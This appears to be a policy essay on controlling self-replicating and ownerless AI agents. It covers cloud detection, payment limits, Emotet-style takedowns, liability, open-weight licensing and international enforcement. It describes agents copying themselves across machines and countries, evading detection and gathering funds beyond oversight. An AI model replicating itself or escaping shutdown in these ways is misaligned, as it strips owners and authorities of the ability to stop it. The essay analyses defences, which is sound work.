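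Cloud companies could also look for unauthorised copies that are already running, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose ten of a company's million machines run such copies. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other machines would produce about 1,009 alerts, of which nine would be correct. The company would need people to check the alerts before it switched anything off.

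### Payment firms

A copy running on a rented machine will stop when nobody pays the rent. Hadfield and colleagues propose compliance checks before agents can make transactions, limits on the kinds of transactions they can make, and procedures for freezing accounts known to be linked to rogue agents. They mainly worry that agents could accumulate wealth faster than regulators can follow, either on a criminal's instructions or, in future, of their own accord. New payment protocols for agents don't address this risk, because they largely standardise how agents pay.

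Limiting what an agent can buy would do more to prevent replication than limiting how much it can spend. If renting a machine to run one copy costs about $1,000 a month, a shop's purchasing agent with a budget of $5,000 a day could pay for 150 copies. The shop needs that budget for stock, but it has no reason to let the agent rent servers.

Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits could drive agents to use cryptocurrencies, which they consider particularly dangerous because these have no significant barrier to entry, no built-in identity checks, no way to reverse a payment and little oversight. Extending customer checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to do uniformly, so they would start with the models, which developers could train to refuse to use cryptocurrencies unless a human explicitly told them to. This might stop an agent from turning to cryptocurrency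 by itself, but it wouldn't stop a criminal, who would give the instruction.

Pearson is more optimistic about payments, because the people who sell the chips, electricity and computing power that agents need mostly want ordinary money. An agent with hidden funds must therefore convert them at some point. Regulators could watch the exchanges where this happens, though they would miss payments to sellers who accept cryptocurrency directly.

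### Internet providers and police

Internet providers can disconnect a machine, and police with a court order can seize it. They have often used these powers against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely.

One of the largest was Emotet, a program that spread through email attachments and let other criminals into the computers it infected. German police began investigating it in August 2018. On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries announced that they had taken over Emotet's control servers. They redirected infected computers to servers run by the police and sent out an update that removed the program on 25 April. American prosecutors said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. But by mid-November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover was announced, somebody had rebuilt it.

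Agents that copy themselves could be harder to remove than Emotet. Emotet's infected computers took instructions from its control servers, so police could disable the whole network from there. The worm that Guan and colleagues built had a similar weakness, because many of its copies depended on a model running on another infected machine. But in Palisade's four-country demonstration, each copy had its own model, so police would have had to find every machine.

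Still, enforcement can work without catching every copy. Suppose each copy makes *r* new copies a week on average, and enforcers then remove a share *d* of the total. The number of copies is multiplied each week by

(1 + *r*)(1 − *d*)

and so falls if *d* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). Suppose there are 40 copies to begin with and enforcers remove 30% a week. If ten copies make one new copy a week between them (*r* = 0.1), about three copies will be left after ten weeks. If every copy makes one a week (*r* = 1), there will be almost 1,160. Customer checks and frozen accounts reduce *r*, while takedowns increase *d*, so several imperfect measures may succeed together where any one of them would fail.

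This calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. Pearson compares repeated shutdowns to antibiotics, which kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. If some copies are better at avoiding detection and pass that ability on to their successors, *d* will fall over time, which is a reason to act while there are few copies.

### How an agent loses its owner

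An agent can lose its owner without copying itself or breaking any rule. Suppose the shop's owner is a sole trader who pays for a year's subscription to the purchasing agent and then dies. The agent will go on ordering stock until the subscription ends, the money runs out or somebody notices.

In the speculative design work *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a more durable version. Their agent runs on a blockchain, pays its own costs and stops when it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it decades later by adding funds. They point out that the owner's death also ends the monitoring and correction that kept the agent's behaviour close to what the owner wanted. The agent may then change as its models are replaced and its memory grows, with nobody checking whether it still does what it was set up to do.

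The law usually provides an owner in such cases. The sole trader's property passes to the estate, and in England the property of a dissolved company normally passes to the Crown. But an executor may not know that the agent exists, and the Crown can give up property it doesn't want. An agent described as ownerless therefore often has a legal owner who doesn't know about it or can't control it.

Other owners choose to be out of reach. They may use false names or live somewhere that won't cooperate with foreign courts, such as North Korea, which is Pearson's example. Pearson also reports that some people deliberately set agents free. An agent that copies itself to a stranger's server, or a sub-agent at the end of a very long chain, may leave no record of where it came from.

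A milder form of the problem occurs inside companies with poor records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes investigators who have identified the agent at fault but can't connect it to an accountable person. Several people may share the account it uses, or the company may not record who gave it each task. The company is still liable, but nobody there may realise that it's their job to switch the agent off. Companies could fix this with existing technology by giving each agent its own account and a named owner.

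An expiry date would help with agents whose owners die or disappear. In the system that Blycha and colleagues propose, an agent loses its authority if its credential expires or it goes too long without checking in, and participating businesses then refuse to deal with it. If the sole trader had to renew the credential every 30 days, the agent could place orders for at most 30 days after the last renewal. The registry would also reject any agent set up to act on its own behalf.

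An expired credential doesn't switch the agent off, though. The agent could still send emails or attack a website that doesn't check credentials. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for a principal, from its ownership, which concerns who keeps it running and can stop it. If nobody holds the mandate, the current owner is responsible. Every agent should have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down.

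### Who should answer for an ownerless agent

The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan tested five existing liability rules, including negligence, product liability and strict liability, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). All five fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't solve this, because it might still have no assets and no human to represent it, and there might be no way to stop it. Fagan adds that an agent with legal personality could create untraceable agents to avoid tax and liability.

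Lawmakers could make the last known principal liable, as English law does with the last keeper of an abandoned animal, so that owners could not escape liability by abandoning their agents. This could be unfair to someone who has sold a business and no longer controls its agent. A fair version would end the seller's liability once the buyer had accepted responsibility on a register. The rule would provide little compensation if the principal is dead or bankrupt, and none if nobody knows who the principal was.

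When an agent is deliberately abandoned, the best fit is to hold whoever released it liable, and criminal penalties may also be justified. But "release" should be defined narrowly, as starting an agent, or leaving one running, without a responsible party. If it included publishing model weights, a developer could be liable for any agent that a stranger built on its model.

A host is easier to find than a hidden owner, since investigators may be able to trace the machine's network address. Fagan notes that American law can already hold a host liable if it knowingly facilitates illegal activity. A notice would establish that the host knew, and the host would then have to suspend the agent or share liability for later harm. However, a competitor could send a false notice about a shop's purchasing agent on the busiest day of the year, and a cautious cloud company might suspend the agent without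 checking the claim. Notices should therefore come from a court or regulator, except where the evidence of an attack is obvious.

Fagan would also find new owners for ownerless agents. If an untraceable agent is on a company's private server, the company would own it. If it is in the cloud, whoever first gained control of it would own it. Governments or charities would pay bounties for agents that aren't otherwise worth capturing. He opposes automatic state ownership because it gives the state no actual control and discourages others from trying to capture the agent.

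This could work for a harmless agent with a profitable business, such as Fagan's automated newsletter. It seems unwise for an agent that can hack, because whoever captured it would gain a dangerous tool. Bounty hunters might also break into innocent people's machines while looking for agents, or secretly release agents in order to catch them. Fagan acknowledges that anti-hacking laws would have to change to permit capture. Police and security firms working under a court order would be safer.

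None of these rules guarantees that a victim gets paid, which is the main reason to combine compulsory insurance with a compensation fund. A fund for victims of ownerless agents would have to decide what counts as proof. It could ask for the victim's records and a prompt police report, since few victims could claim if it required the agent's logs, and accepting any unexplained loss would attract fraud.

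Governments also need the power to stop an agent before anyone knows who owns it. Pearson quotes Rajagopalan's comparison with ships at sea. States can take enforcement action against a ship just because it has no nationality, and an agent that can't present a registration could likewise be "presumptively unlawful", so any provider could refuse to serve it. That presumption would be too harsh while registration is voluntary, since most unregistered agents would be harmless.

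If an agent is causing serious harm, a regulator could order its host to suspend it immediately and keep a copy as evidence. A judge would have to confirm the order within a few days. Anyone could object by claiming the agent, but would then become its responsible party. If other businesses depended on the agent, the judge could appoint somebody to run it while those businesses found a replacement.

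This table shows who might pay and who could stop the agent in each case:

| How the agent lost its owner | Who could pay | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner died | The estate, then a fund | The executor or the host |
| The company dissolved | Its insurer, if the policy still applies, then a fund | The host |
| The owner is hiding | A fund, which could recover the money if police find the owner | The host |
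| The owner is out of reach abroad | Any assets the owner has in the victim's country, then a fund | The host, if it is within reach |
| The owner released it on purpose | Whoever released it, then a fund | That person, if they still have control, or the host |
| It copied itself | The original agent's responsible party, then a fund | The host |

The host appears in every row, so an agent that runs on its own hijacked or privately owned machine is much harder to deal with. Such an agent is the most worrying kind of "wolf" in the canine framework. Hu and Fangting expect that authorities who can't shut these agents down will try to quarantine them, for instance by having websites delist them and the issuers of some cryptocurrencies freeze their funds. They also predict that some people will defend ownerless agents, much as Americans protect wild mustangs, which descend from domestic horses.

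### Licensing open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, update every copy or see who is running one. Nobody can control all the copies after publication, which is the main argument for requiring a licence to publish. A regulator could test the model on realistic networks and refuse the licence if the model could find machines, break in and keep copies running. The developer could still offer a refused model through its own servers, where it can close accounts.

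The first argument against licensing is that defenders need open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in. Small companies and researchers also use open models because they are cheap and keep data private. A licence that took a year and cost $2 million would leave the market to a few large companies. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. Its advice predates the replication tests of 2025 and 2026, so it deserves less weight on the risk of self-replication.

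Licensing in one country might also achieve little. The Qwen and GLM models that did well in replication tests come from Chinese companies, which could publish their next models whatever the United States decided. If Zhou and Freeman's forecast about smaller models is right, a licence that covered only the largest models would also soon miss many capable ones.

These objections rule out requiring a licence for all open-weight models, but not a narrower requirement for the most dangerous ones. A model that can spread through well-defended networks without help would be dangerous enough to justify delaying its release, even if another country published something similar eight months later. Defenders could use those months to fix weaknesses, especially if the developer gave them early access to the model. The delay would be less useful if foreign developers were only a few weeks behind.

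### Hosts in other countries

A national ban binds hosts in that country, but copies can cross borders quickly. Palisade's demonstration spanned four countries, so police would have had to work through four legal systems to seize every machine.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its members to keep a contact point available at all hours and lets them ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. Preserving data doesn't stop an agent, but countries that agreed on a replication ban could use the same contact points to request that an agent be suspended within hours. China, India and Russia had not joined the convention by 2025.

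Countries that make AI chips can also impose conditions on foreign hosts. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes an American export rule that requires customer checks and restricts who can use the exported chips remotely. A government could add a requirement that hosts respond to suspension requests. But the existing rule covers only a narrow range of older AI chips, and export conditions would not apply to chips that a host already owns or buys elsewhere.

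Governments could also cut off a host that repeatedly ignored requests, by telling banks not to pay it and internet providers not to carry its traffic. This should be a last resort, because if the host had 10,000 honest customers and one rogue agent, it would punish those customers too.

### What an international ban could verify

Inspectors could not verify that no agent in a country had copied itself. The weights of a model that can replicate may fit on a portable drive, and a machine running a copy looks much like any other machine. Whether a copy is authorised depends on an agreement between people, which no satellite or power meter can detect. Nuclear inspection is easier because inspectors can count scarce materials, whereas copying a model doesn't use up the original.

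Regulators could check some of what large-scale copying depends on. Large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide, and sales records show where many AI chips went. Anyone can download a published model and test whether it replicates. These checks would work best for models that need many expensive chips, and worst for the small models that are improving fastest.

Inspectors could also test whether each country enforces the ban. They might try to rent AI chips from 100 companies without proper identification, and count how many agree. They could also set up a harmless test agent, ask the authorities to suspend it and time the response. If 40 companies agreed, or the authorities took three weeks to suspend the agent, the country would clearly not be enforcing the ban. Good results would show only that the country could act on a copy once somebody had found it.
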